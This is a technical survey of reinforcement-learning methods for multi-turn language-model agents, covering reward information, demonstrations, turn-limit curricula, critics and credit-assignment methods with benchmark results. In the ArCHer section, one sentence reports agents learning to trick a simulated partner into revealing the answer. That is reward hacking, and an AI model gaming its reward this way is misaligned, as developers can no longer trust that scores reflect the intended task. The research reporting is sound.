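Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* tests more directly whether the number of bits matters. The company first used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It then trained a fresh copy of the original model by having it write its own solutions while the reinforcement-trained model scored every token. The copy matched that model in under 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company estimates that this method used 50 to 100 times less compute.

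More feedback per episode clearly made learning faster. But the teacher already had a good strategy, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to find it. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute for this search. Seventy updates is also not many, which fits the view that a strong base model needs only a small correction.

The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has worked well, and suggests that it teaches narrow skills in great depth while doing little for abilities outside the training tasks. The reply based on relevance implies much the same, because a reward for one kind of task contains no information about the others. They still disagree about whether the low bit count will seriously slow further progress. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing, each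 tenfold increase would still produce the same gain, so progress would not level off sooner. Returns would shrink faster only if information per token kept falling during training, which could happen as episodes get longer.

### Starting with demonstrations

Both sides expect reinforcement learning to work poorly when the starting model is weak. On Ord's account, a model that rarely succeeds gets almost no information. On the other account, a few bits of information can make a small correction but can't teach a model skills it lacks altogether.

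*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that operate copies of real websites, including a shop and a discussion forum, and receive a reward of 1 or 0. Before this training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters completed 6.1% of the 165 test tasks. Training it to imitate 9,460 recorded episodes raised this to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning on 647 other tasks then raised it to 33.9%. When the team skipped the imitation step, reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse.

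The bit count doesn't fully explain that failure. A success rate of 6.1% gives 0.33 bits per episode, while 20.0% gives 0.72. If every task were equally hard, about 60% of groups of eight episodes would contain no success at the lower rate, compared with 17% at the higher one. Judging by these figures, learning should have been two or three times slower, but it should not have failed. Wei and colleagues suspect that untrained models do badly at these tasks because they don't understand how web pages are structured or how to operate them. Demonstrations can teach this directly.

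A low starting score does not always prevent learning either. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, where it initially completed 2.08% of tasks. After 200 updates with GRPO, it completed between 21% and 39%, depending on how the researchers limited the number of turns. The models and tasks differ from those in *WebAgent-R1*, but the contrast suggests that a developer can't tell from the average success rate alone whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning.

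Wei and colleagues' results also support the idea that the reward's few bits of information bear directly on the task. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, imitation reached 20.6%, and imitating only successful episodes reached 23.0%. Reinforcement learning reached 44.8%, even though it gets only one number per episode, while imitation learns from every token. Some of the comparison figures come from earlier work, so the conditions may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain all of a gap of over 20 points.

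*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations for much longer tasks. Its 106-billion-parameter agent reads a machine-learning paper and tries to reproduce the paper's code and experiments. The main test, PaperBench, contains 20 such papers and scores each attempt out of 100 against a detailed checklist. To get the demonstrations, the researchers collected thousands of attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on other papers and kept the good attempts.

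Many of these recordings were too long for the model to process at once. The team cut them into overlapping pieces and began every piece with the part where the agent reads the paper, so that the model could always see the task. Training on the pieces raised the PaperBench score from 38.63 to 55.92. The average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733, and from an hour and a half to almost nine hours.

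Reinforcement learning later brought the score to 62.59, so demonstrations account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement. But the final model still trailed Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.75. A developer trying to build the strongest model has no better model to copy, although it can use recordings of people or of its own model's earlier successes.

Demonstrations also share a weakness with other off-policy data, which is that the model practises in situations someone else got into. Thinking Machines notes that this matters most on long tasks, where an early mistake can lead the model further and further from anything in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes, so it is useful after demonstrations even when the model has learned most of the task from them.

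### Empty groups and partial credit

If most GRPO groups contain no success, the simplest response is to drop those groups and keep generating until the batch has enough useful ones. This keeps the size of each update steady but still wastes most of the compute, because the developer has to run a group to find out that it is useless.

To get 64 useful groups of eight, a developer would need to run about 135 groups, or 1,100 episodes, with the 95%-per-turn agent from the table. With the 90% agent, the developer would need about 1,600 groups, or over 12,000 episodes. Even with groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, the 90% agent would fail every attempt in 72% of groups.

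A developer can save more compute by skipping tasks it predicts are hopeless for the model. But the model may then never practise its hardest tasks, so the developer needs to try them again as the model improves.

Partial credit addresses the problem more directly, since two failed attempts can then receive different scores. In *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of researchers' comments on the subject, Susan Zhang observes that the limit of about one bit comes from using a single pass-or-fail reward for the whole episode, not from reinforcement learning itself. For example, a checklist with ten equally weighted items has 11 possible scores and can carry up to about 3.5 bits.

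Ord is sceptical about how far this can go. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but a model might extract only a few useful bits from it. The reward could also encourage the wrong behaviour. If the support agent got a point for asking for an order number, it might learn to ask every customer, including those who had already given one.

Liu and colleagues used partial credit in *KLong*'s reinforcement learning. A program built a checklist for each training paper from the paper's text and official code, and a second language model graded the agent's work against it. An attempt that scored 45 could count as better than one that scored 40, although neither reproduced the paper. The grader gave higher scores than PaperBench's official one, with GPT-5 getting 60.66 instead of 52.31, but it ranked three test models in the same order. Under GRPO, scoring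 every attempt too high by the same amount does little harm, but errors that favour one attempt over another matter much more. The published results compare stages of training and don't isolate the effect of the graded reward, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

### Letting episodes grow longer

Another approach is to begin with short tasks, where success is common, and lengthen them as the model improves. In a mathematical analysis of this approach, Motwani and colleagues showed that the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to N × s, where N is the number of episodes in a batch and s is the probability of success. When s shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, N has to grow exponentially to keep the ratio the same. For the 95%-per-turn agent, going from 50 turns to 100 cuts the success rate from 7.7% to 0.6%. It then needs 13 times as many episodes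 for an equally clear signal, and each episode is twice as long.

Their alternative is to train on one step until the model nearly always gets it right, then on two steps, and so on. To succeed half the time at a 50-step task, the model must get each step right about 98.6% of the time before training moves on to the next. With this approach, the batch size needs to grow only in proportion to the number of steps, and the total number of samples grows polynomially instead of exponentially. In the same mathematical model, a reward after every correct step helps in a similar way.

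The proof assumes that each step depends on a separate set of parameters and that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. Neither is strictly true of a language model, but the order of training also mattered in the researchers' experiment with chained mathematics problems. The untrained model solved 3.57% of five-problem chains. Training on chains of one to five problems, in order of length, raised this to 9.82%. With the same amount of compute, a model trained only on five-problem chains solved 1.49%, and one trained on a random mixture of lengths solved none.

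Agent tasks are harder to shorten, because half a software repair may not be a meaningful task. Researchers have therefore often kept the task whole and limited the time or number of turns. A shorter chain of problems is easier, so the model succeeds more often, but cutting off a long task early makes success less likely, and with a pass-or-fail reward the unfinished episode scores zero. However, failed episodes use less compute under such a limit, and the agent has less opportunity to wander.

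*KLong* avoids the zero score by combining time limits with partial credit, so that unfinished code can still earn points. Some of its tasks take more than 12 hours, too long to run in full during training. Liu and colleagues limited attempts to two hours at first, then four, then six. The PaperBench score rose from 55.92 before reinforcement learning to 57.29, 58.65 and 62.59 after the three stages.

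Each stage also added training, and the published comparison doesn't include a run that used a six-hour limit from the start. The whole sequence improved the scores, but we can't tell whether lengthening the limit was the reason. Gains on other tests were small, as we would expect from Ord's argument about narrow skills. The reinforcement-learning stage raised the number of real software bugs the agent fixed from 304 to 314 out of 500, and the number of difficult command-line tasks it completed from 7 to 8 out of 48.

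Zhang and colleagues compared growing turn limits with fixed ones. They first trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with limits from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from about 17% with a 10-turn limit to about 60% with a 30-turn limit. Limits above 30 turns made training more expensive without consistently improving results. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, scores levelled off at about 20 turns.

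Elastic Horizon tries to find this point during training. It records how many turns each of the last 100 successful episodes took, and finds the length that 90% of them stayed within, P90. It then adds ten turns to leave room for harder tasks and moves the limit K a tenth of the way towards the result:

K_new = 0.9 K + 0.1 (P90 + 10)

If the limit is 15 turns and 90% of successes took 14 or fewer, the target is 24 and the new limit is 15.9. The limit can also fall. In one test, it started at 50 and came down because successful episodes were shorter.

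The researchers compared this with two fixed turn limits and two schedules that only increase the limit. ScalingInter raises it steadily from 10 to 50 turns, and TTI raises it in stages from 15 to 50. The table gives average success rates over eight attempts.

| Turn limit | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.49% | 66.87% | 56.57% | 68.80% |
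| Fixed at 50 | 31.14% | 60.37% | 65.78% | 64.12% |
| TTI | 37.28% | 55.75% | 60.08% | 70.54% |
| ScalingInter | 36.18% | 69.12% | 67.54% | 70.17% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.47% | 71.62% | 77.85% | 73.62% |

Elastic Horizon came first in all four comparisons, but three of its leads over the next-best method were only two or three points, which could be chance. Its 10-point lead with the larger model on AppWorld is more persuasive, and in that experiment it also used up to 25% fewer tokens per update than the fixed 50-turn limit. Relying on a single fixed limit is risky because the better limit varied by benchmark. At both model sizes, 50 turns beat 15 on AppWorld but did worse on BFCL, where the smaller model's training also became unstable with the longer limit.

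The method relies on measuring successful episodes, so if the agent almost never succeeds, the limit stays where the developer set it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may delay adaptation on very hard tasks. They suggest measuring partial progress instead, but someone would have to define progress for each kind of task.

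## Working out which turns earned the reward

Easier tasks and partial credit give the algorithm a more informative score, but that score still covers everything the agent did in the episode. Credit assignment means working out how much each turn contributed to the score. GRPO skips this step and gives every token in an episode the same advantage.

Suppose the customer with the double-charge complaint did order twice by mistake, and the support agent handles the complaint successfully in only one of four attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success receives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure receives −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

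| Episode | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the wrong customer's account, noticed, asked about order numbers, cancelled the duplicate order | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Asked about order numbers, then refunded the wrong order | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Blamed a bank hold without checking | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Asked about order numbers, but the customer never replied | 0 | −0.58 |

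The update makes the agent more likely to open the wrong account, because that mistake happened to occur in the episode that succeeded. Episodes 2 and 4 also reduce the credit for the sensible question about order numbers, leaving it with a net +0.57 across the group, well below the mistake's.

Over many groups, these accidents tend to cancel out. If opening the wrong account makes failure more likely, GRPO will eventually penalize that mistake more than it rewards it. Its credit assignment is therefore about right on average but very noisy, so the developer has to run more episodes to average the noise out.

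Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. Training on episodes of 500 actions could therefore require a batch up to about 100 times as large as training on episodes of 5, assuming the underlying gradient stays the same size. If success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer, the required batch size can grow exponentially, as Motwani and colleagues found.

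### What a critic adds

A critic predicts the final reward from the history so far. If its prediction rises after a turn, the turn probably helped. The change is

δ_t = r_t + γ V(h_(t+1)) − V(h_t)

where r_t is any reward that arrives after turn t, and γ is the discount factor, here set to 1. PPO usually combines these changes through generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

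The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of what happens later counts towards an earlier turn.

Suppose the critic's prediction in episode 2 starts at 0.56, the agent's usual success rate. It rises to 0.90 when the customer confirms that there are two order numbers, and drops to 0.10 when the agent refunds the wrong order. The agent then closes the conversation and receives a reward of 0.

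| Turn | GRPO | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0.5 | Critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about order numbers | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.09 | +0.34 |
| Refunds the wrong order | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.80 |
| Closes the conversation | −0.58 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 1, most of the blame moves to the refund, but the question is still penalized for a mistake that came after it. With λ = 0, the question gets the correct credit if the critic's prediction is accurate. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0.40 after the customer's answer, the question would have scored −0.16.

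Relying on later predictions this way is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise but adds bias, meaning errors that do not average out with more data of the same kind.

### ArCHer: judging turns and training tokens

A critic can evaluate each token or each complete message, and both choices caused problems in early multi-turn work. ILQL, one of the methods compared in *LMRL Gym*, evaluates individual tokens, so information about a final reward has to pass back through the episode one token at a time.

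In the ArCHer experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that ILQL took more than 10 days to converge on one task, while filtered imitation took less than a day. They also proved that errors can build up. Their upper bound on a token-level critic's error in estimating advantages is γ√L times the bound for a turn-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With L = 64 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 7.6 times as large, though the difference in practice may be smaller.

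Treating a whole message as one action shortens the episode but creates a vast number of possible actions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token messages. Many value-based methods need to find the best action at every step. CHAI, a dialogue method from 2022, avoids searching every possible message by drawing a few candidates from a frozen imitation model and sending the one its critic scores highest.

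The frozen model limits how much CHAI can improve. If the model generates a useful question once in 100 attempts, a set of five candidates will include that question only about 5% of the time. Drawing more candidates would help, but CHAI with five candidates already took about four times as long to run as ArCHer.

ArCHer uses a critic that evaluates complete messages and a policy that learns token by token. The critic has two parts. Q estimates the final return after a particular message, and V estimates the average return over the messages the policy might write. Their loss functions are

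J_Q(θ) = E[ ( Q_θ(h, a) − r − γ V_ψ̄(h′) )² ]

J_V(ψ) = E[ ( V_ψ(h) − Q_θ̄(h, a) )² ]

Here h is the history, a is a message, r is the reward that follows, and h′ is the history after the other party responds. The bars mark copies of the two networks that are updated slowly to keep the targets from changing abruptly.

For the loss J_Q, the message, the reward and the response all come from a store of past conversations, including some by older versions of the policy. For the loss J_V, the history comes from that store, but the current policy writes a new message, which Q scores. The critic can therefore learn from old conversations and still estimate what the current policy would achieve, which makes ArCHer off-policy at the level of turns.

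The policy then maximises

J(φ) = E[ Σ_i A(h, a) log π_φ(a_i | h, a_1, …, a_(i−1)) ]

where a_i is the i-th token of the message and A(h, a) is the message's advantage, which comes from the critic's Q and V. Apart from where the score comes from, this step is very close to single-turn RLHF. The critic replaces the reward model, and the policy can practise new messages without a customer to answer them.

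All tokens in a message still share one advantage. Zhou and colleagues added a second, token-level baseline to reduce the remaining noise. It helped considerably on Guess My City, where the agent's messages are longer and more varied, but it required training another network.

### What ArCHer achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on five tasks, which were a detective game, two versions of Twenty Questions, Guess My City, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy an item that matches a request. ArCHer did best on four and matched the best earlier method on the detective game. Filtered imitation learned quickly and then stopped improving. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often settled at a lower score.

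ArCHer's most striking advantage was over PPO on the full Twenty Questions task. The hidden word comes from a list of 157, and the agent loses a point for each question until it finds the word, up to 20. PPO improved reliably only with at least 1,024 new episodes per update. It needed over 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

A return of −17 is only three points better than never finding the word, so the hundredfold saving applies to an early stage of learning. The saving is also in conversations rather than computing. ArCHer made 50 critic updates and 3 policy updates after each round of new conversations, and trained the critic alone for the first 10 to 20 rounds. The extra computing is worthwhile when conversations are slow or expensive to collect, but not when they are nearly free.

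Old data seemed to matter, because learning became unstable when the team kept only the 48 most recent conversations of Guess My City. Replacing bootstrapping with direct predictions of the final return sped up early learning but made later learning unreliable.

The main experiments used GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues tried the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only on the smaller version of Twenty Questions, which has a list of ten words, so four good yes-or-no questions can identify any of them. Mistral learned the game much faster than GPT-2 and did not need to imitate examples first. This is encouraging, but the game was too easy to show whether ArCHer would work for a large model on a long coding task.

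The trained agents also had obvious weaknesses. In one failed game of Twenty Questions, the agent asked nine times in a row whether the object was a clarinet. In Guess My City, it learned to trick the simulated partner into naming the city, until the team blocked those answers. Better credit assignment would not have prevented the trick, because the environment rewarded it.

### Why developers dropped critics

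About a year after ArCHer appeared, most open-source developers were moving away from critics altogether. Wei, Pu and colleagues attribute this to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Developers said they switched because GRPO used less memory and was simpler to implement, and because critics' predictions were unreliable.

There were good reasons to train without a critic on reasoning problems with a single answer. A critic the size of the policy is a second large model to train, while generating several answers to one prompt is comparatively easy. The critic also did not always help. *SPPO* (2026) reports that standard PPO struggled to consistently improve on the starting model in this setting.

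Early results with agents also gave developers little reason to train a separate value network, which PPO needs and GRPO does not. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue et al., May 2025) compared the two methods on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that can take up to 50 steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO completed 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks and GRPO 72.8%. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%. Feng and colleagues also note that PPO needs more tuning and longer training.

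The learning rates of the critic and the policy can be difficult to tune. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the critic's rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's. Even small changes to either rate could make training unstable or stop it from working.

### How GRPO fails over several turns

Li and colleagues nevertheless brought the critic back after studying GRPO on WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot undo a bad push. Their GRPO runs often collapsed suddenly. The collapses were most frequent on WebShop with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote long reasoning before each action, so they looked for a cause in that setup.

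They first removed the division by the standard deviation, in case it was making the advantages swing wildly, but the runs still crashed. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference. Using more distinct tasks in each batch, with fewer attempts at each, delayed the crash slightly.

Li and colleagues concluded that GRPO itself was the problem, because it gives easy and difficult turns the same advantage and its estimates are especially noisy when the environment is unpredictable. They suggest that the model then trains too much on the easier turns until it collapses. The failed fixes rule out some simpler explanations, but the experiments do not test this explanation directly. Long reasoning clearly contributed too, because GRPO trained the same model without a crash once they turned the reasoning off.

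Li and colleagues' alternative, Turn-PPO, treats each turn as one step. In ordinary token-level PPO, the history usually grows by one token, but between replies it grows by a whole web page or tool result. Li and colleagues argue that this mixture makes prediction harder for the critic. Turn-PPO uses the critic's prediction once per turn, after the environment's latest message, and gives the whole reply one advantage.

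Treating each turn as one step also makes it practical to set λ and γ below 1. If λ is 0.9, an event 10 turns later still counts for 35% of its full weight. With tokens as steps, an event 1,000 tokens later would count for practically nothing, so Li and colleagues had to keep both settings at 1. With turns as steps, the best values were λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

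| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Token-level PPO finished every run that GRPO did not, so most of the gain in stability came from having a critic. The further gain from using turns instead of tokens is clear on Sokoban, but on WebShop it is small enough to be due to chance.

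Some of that further gain may also have come from smaller updates. Turn-PPO clips the probability ratio of a complete reply, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, the reply becomes 49% more likely, which is past the usual clipping limit of 20%. Li and colleagues observed much more clipping with Turn-PPO and credit that clipping with making learning smoother.

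*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for aligning updates with turns. In models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, its critic predicted final rewards better than PPO's late in training, although both critics learned from the same kind of target. But there was only one run per method at each size, and each critic predicted rewards for its own policy's episodes, so one critic may have had easier episodes to predict.

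### Comparing different actions in the same place

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, assigns credit to turns without a critic. The most direct way to judge an action would be to return to the same point, try several alternatives and see how each one ends. But trying eight alternatives at each of 50 steps would take 400 extra partial episodes to judge one original episode.

GiGPO instead looks for comparisons that already exist. GRPO runs a group of episodes from the same starting point, and these often pass through the same web page or room. GiGPO collects every visit to an identical state and compares what happened after each action. The return from step t is

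R_t = Σ_(k≥t) γ^(k−t) r_k

The step's advantage is R_t minus the average return of all actions taken from that state, and this difference can optionally be divided by the standard deviation of those returns. GiGPO adds the step's advantage to the episode's ordinary GRPO advantage with equal weight.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results. In one episode, the agent clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the successful purchase comes one step after the click on the first item:

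| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage, without division |
|---|---|---|
| Click the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but the mistaken click still gets a positive score. It scores lower than the correct click only because it delayed the reward by two steps. GiGPO is therefore better at finding actions that led to failure than at finding mistakes the agent recovered from, at least until the group contains more examples.

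Over 65% of states in ALFWorld appeared more than once, partly because untrained agents move in loops, so there were many comparisons to make. Finding the repeated states and computing the extra advantages took about half a second per update, compared with six minutes for everything else. The version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation beat GRPO on ALFWorld by 13.3 percentage points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12.6 with the 7-billion-parameter model, and on WebShop by 10.6 and 9.1 points. Removing either the episode advantage or the step advantage made results substantially worse.

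Real customer conversations would produce far fewer matches, since two customers rarely use the same words. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that noise and small differences can hide equivalent states, and suggest approximate matching. If no states match, GiGPO becomes GRPO. Matching can also group situations that differ in an important way, because an agent that returns to a results page may have learned something since its first visit.

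### Separating the plan from the steps

HiPER, by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), starts from the observation that long tasks tend to divide into stages. To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, an agent has to find the cup, wash it and put it away, and each stage takes several actions. HiPER has the agent write down its current subgoal. At every turn, the agent decides whether to keep or replace it, then chooses an action.

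One critic with two outputs evaluates these decisions. V_low predicts the final return if the agent continues with its current subgoal, and V_high predicts the return if it chooses a new one. An action gets credit from changes within its stage, while a subgoal gets credit for the whole stage. If a 30-turn task has five subgoals, credit for choosing subgoals has to propagate back over only five steps.

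The decision to replace a subgoal has its own advantage:

A_switch = (q − β)(V_high − V_low)

Here q is 1 if the agent switches subgoals and 0 if it keeps the current one, and β is the probability it assigned to switching. Suppose a new subgoal would raise the predicted return from 0.5 to 0.6, and β is 0.3. The credit is then 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.07 for switching and −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03 for keeping.

Peng and colleagues used the same benchmarks and base models as Feng and colleagues. They took some of the comparison figures from the GiGPO paper and repeated the PPO and GRPO runs on ALFWorld. The table shows success rates. For GiGPO, each column gives the result from the better of its two versions.

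| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Feng and colleagues | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| PPO, Peng and colleagues | 68.2% | 82.8% | – | – |
| GRPO, Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, Peng and colleagues | 71.1% | 85.4% | – | – |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

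HiPER scored highest throughout. With the larger model, it passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. But the baseline scores can vary a lot between repeated runs. PPO's score with the smaller model differs by almost 14 points between the two papers, as much as GiGPO's lead over GRPO. With the later GRPO score for the 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO's lead shrinks from 13 points to about 5.

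Peng and colleagues also tested how much of HiPER's gain came from writing down subgoals. With HiPER's prompt format but not its credit method, PPO's ALFWorld score with the smaller model rose from 68.2% to 81.3%, which accounts for nearly half of HiPER's lead over PPO. GiGPO rose to 91.1% with the format, 4.2 points below HiPER, which is a small gap for an average of three runs. GRPO did not benefit, scoring 69.8% with the format and 71.1% without it.

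A follow-up casts doubt on whether HiPER's subgoals work as intended. Peng and colleagues had reported that their agents learned to keep a subgoal for several steps. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with HiPER. On 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, the agent replaced a subgoal it had set only one turn earlier. Despite these short-lived subgoals, it completed 83.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.5% for GRPO.

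STAC subtracts a small penalty from the advantage of a keep-or-switch decision if the agent changes its subgoal too soon or keeps it too long. Premature changes fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. Success rose by about 8 points on both tasks, to 91.4% in ALFWorld and 69.3% in WebShop. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ALFWorld success rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. Each result averages only three runs, but the larger gain with Llama is unlikely to be noise.

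These experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, and up to that size they show no clear sign that credit assignment matters less as models grow. HiPER's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld fell from 46 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 24 at 1.5 billion and 12 at 7 billion, but the larger models had less room to improve. HiPER eliminated 73%, 84% and 82% of the failures that remained under GRPO at the three sizes. These results come from only two papers and a benchmark that is now nearly solved.

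### Why some developers want critics back

GRPO also poses a more practical problem for developers of coding agents. The harness, the program that runs a model's tools and manages its context, may summarise a long history or pass part of a job to a second agent. One session then becomes several training samples with different beginnings. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says this makes it hard to decide which samples belong in the same group. A critic can instead judge each sample from its own history.

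The KAT-Coder developers had two further reasons for returning to PPO. During training, a critic can use information hidden from the policy, such as test results, which makes its predictions more accurate. PPO also let them penalise a faulty tool call or a harmful edit without penalising the rest of the episode. Such penalties are a simple form of process reward, a score for an individual step. The developers gave these as reasons for a design choice, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

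*T1* (2026), a report on a command-line agent, describes a trial of GRPO. The reward fluctuated without a clear trend, and the agent solved 46 of 89 held-out tasks after both 10 and 20 updates. The developers chose PPO with a full-size critic instead. Two early checkpoints are weak evidence against GRPO, but the developers' argument about compute is persuasive. GRPO has to repeat each task several times to get a baseline, and each repetition takes more compute as episodes get longer. With a critic, the same compute can be spread over more tasks. Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization, another recent method, also uses a critic.

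The extra memory may be a smaller obstacle than developers once thought. In *SPPO*, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic had the best average score of all the methods tested. But the tests used single-turn reasoning problems, and the critic only had to predict whether the model would solve each one. Tracking progress through a long software repair is probably harder.

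Wei, Pu and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They describe each method by two numbers. Its alignment, c, measures how closely its average update points in the right direction, with 1 being perfect. Its noise scale, ν, measures how much individual updates vary. For a batch of B episodes, the expected alignment of an update is approximately

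c / √(1 + ν/B)

A critic lowers ν, but its errors may also lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 episodes, the alignment of PPO's updates is 0.50 and that of GRPO's is 0.25. With 4,096 episodes, PPO's alignment is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90. The two are equal at 1,500 episodes. Beyond that, GRPO stays ahead because more data does not remove PPO's bias.

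The experiments broadly followed this pattern. On single-turn mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed a batch of about 1,000 episodes to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, and 256 to match a version that relied on it only lightly. On terminal tasks with up to 64 turns and a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch tested, 2,048 episodes.

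The terminal result comes from one training run per setting. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, including the correct answer in the mathematics runs, so a developer without such information might see less benefit. Still, the comparison explains why earlier studies could reach opposite conclusions by testing only one batch size each.

Once GRPO caught up, it needed less compute for the same performance because it had no critic to train. A developer who can run 2,000 episodes per update may therefore have little use for a critic. At 64 turns per episode, that is 128,000 turns per update, which is feasible when a turn takes seconds. When each episode takes hours, a critic is much more likely to be worth training.

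## Reducing conversations to single-turn training problems

Most of these methods learn from many fresh attempts at the same task. A developer can restart a coding task thousands of times but can't repeat a complaint with the same customer, who would remember the first conversation. Old transcripts are only a partial substitute because they cover just the replies the agent actually gave. If a human agent blamed a bank hold and the customer thanked them and left, the transcript doesn't show how that customer would have answered a question about order numbers.

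Several research groups have tried to keep the tools of single-turn RLHF while changing what the score measures or where the conversation history comes from.

### Whose conversation the model continues

The simplest approach treats everything before the last reply as one long prompt and trains the model only on that reply. This turns the conversation into a contextual bandit, so existing RLHF software can handle it. But the earlier turns came from someone else, so the approach shares the weakness of other off-policy data. A support agent trained on transcripts from experienced staff, for example, only learns to continue conversations that are already going well. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between training and real use covariate shift. The model also never learns how an early reply affects later ones.

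Their experiments separate the two problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user and a reward model scoring each conversation. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 500 test conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each of four trained versions to the original, all using the same update rule.

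| Source of earlier turns | Replies trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Dataset | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model's own conversations | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Model's own conversations | Any turn (REFUEL) | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

The conventional version in the first row did best at turn 1, but by turn 5 it was no better than the original model. At turn 5, changing either the histories or the choice of replies helped, and REFUEL, which changes both, did best. With 500 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the 11-point gap between the first and last rows at turn 5 is convincing, but the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

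In REFUEL, the model and the simulated user first hold a complete conversation. The program picks one of the model's turns at random, goes back to that point, and has the model write a different reply and carry on to the end. The reward model scores both conversations. Since they share the same beginning, the difference in their scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply was than the other. Training then minimises

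( (1/η) [ ln( π(a|h) / π_old(a|h) ) − ln( π(a′|h) / π_old(a′|h) ) ] − [ R(τ) − R(τ′) ] )²

where a and a′ are the two replies, h is the shared history, and η controls the size of the update. REFUEL doesn't need a critic, because any quantity that depends only on the history cancels out in the subtraction.

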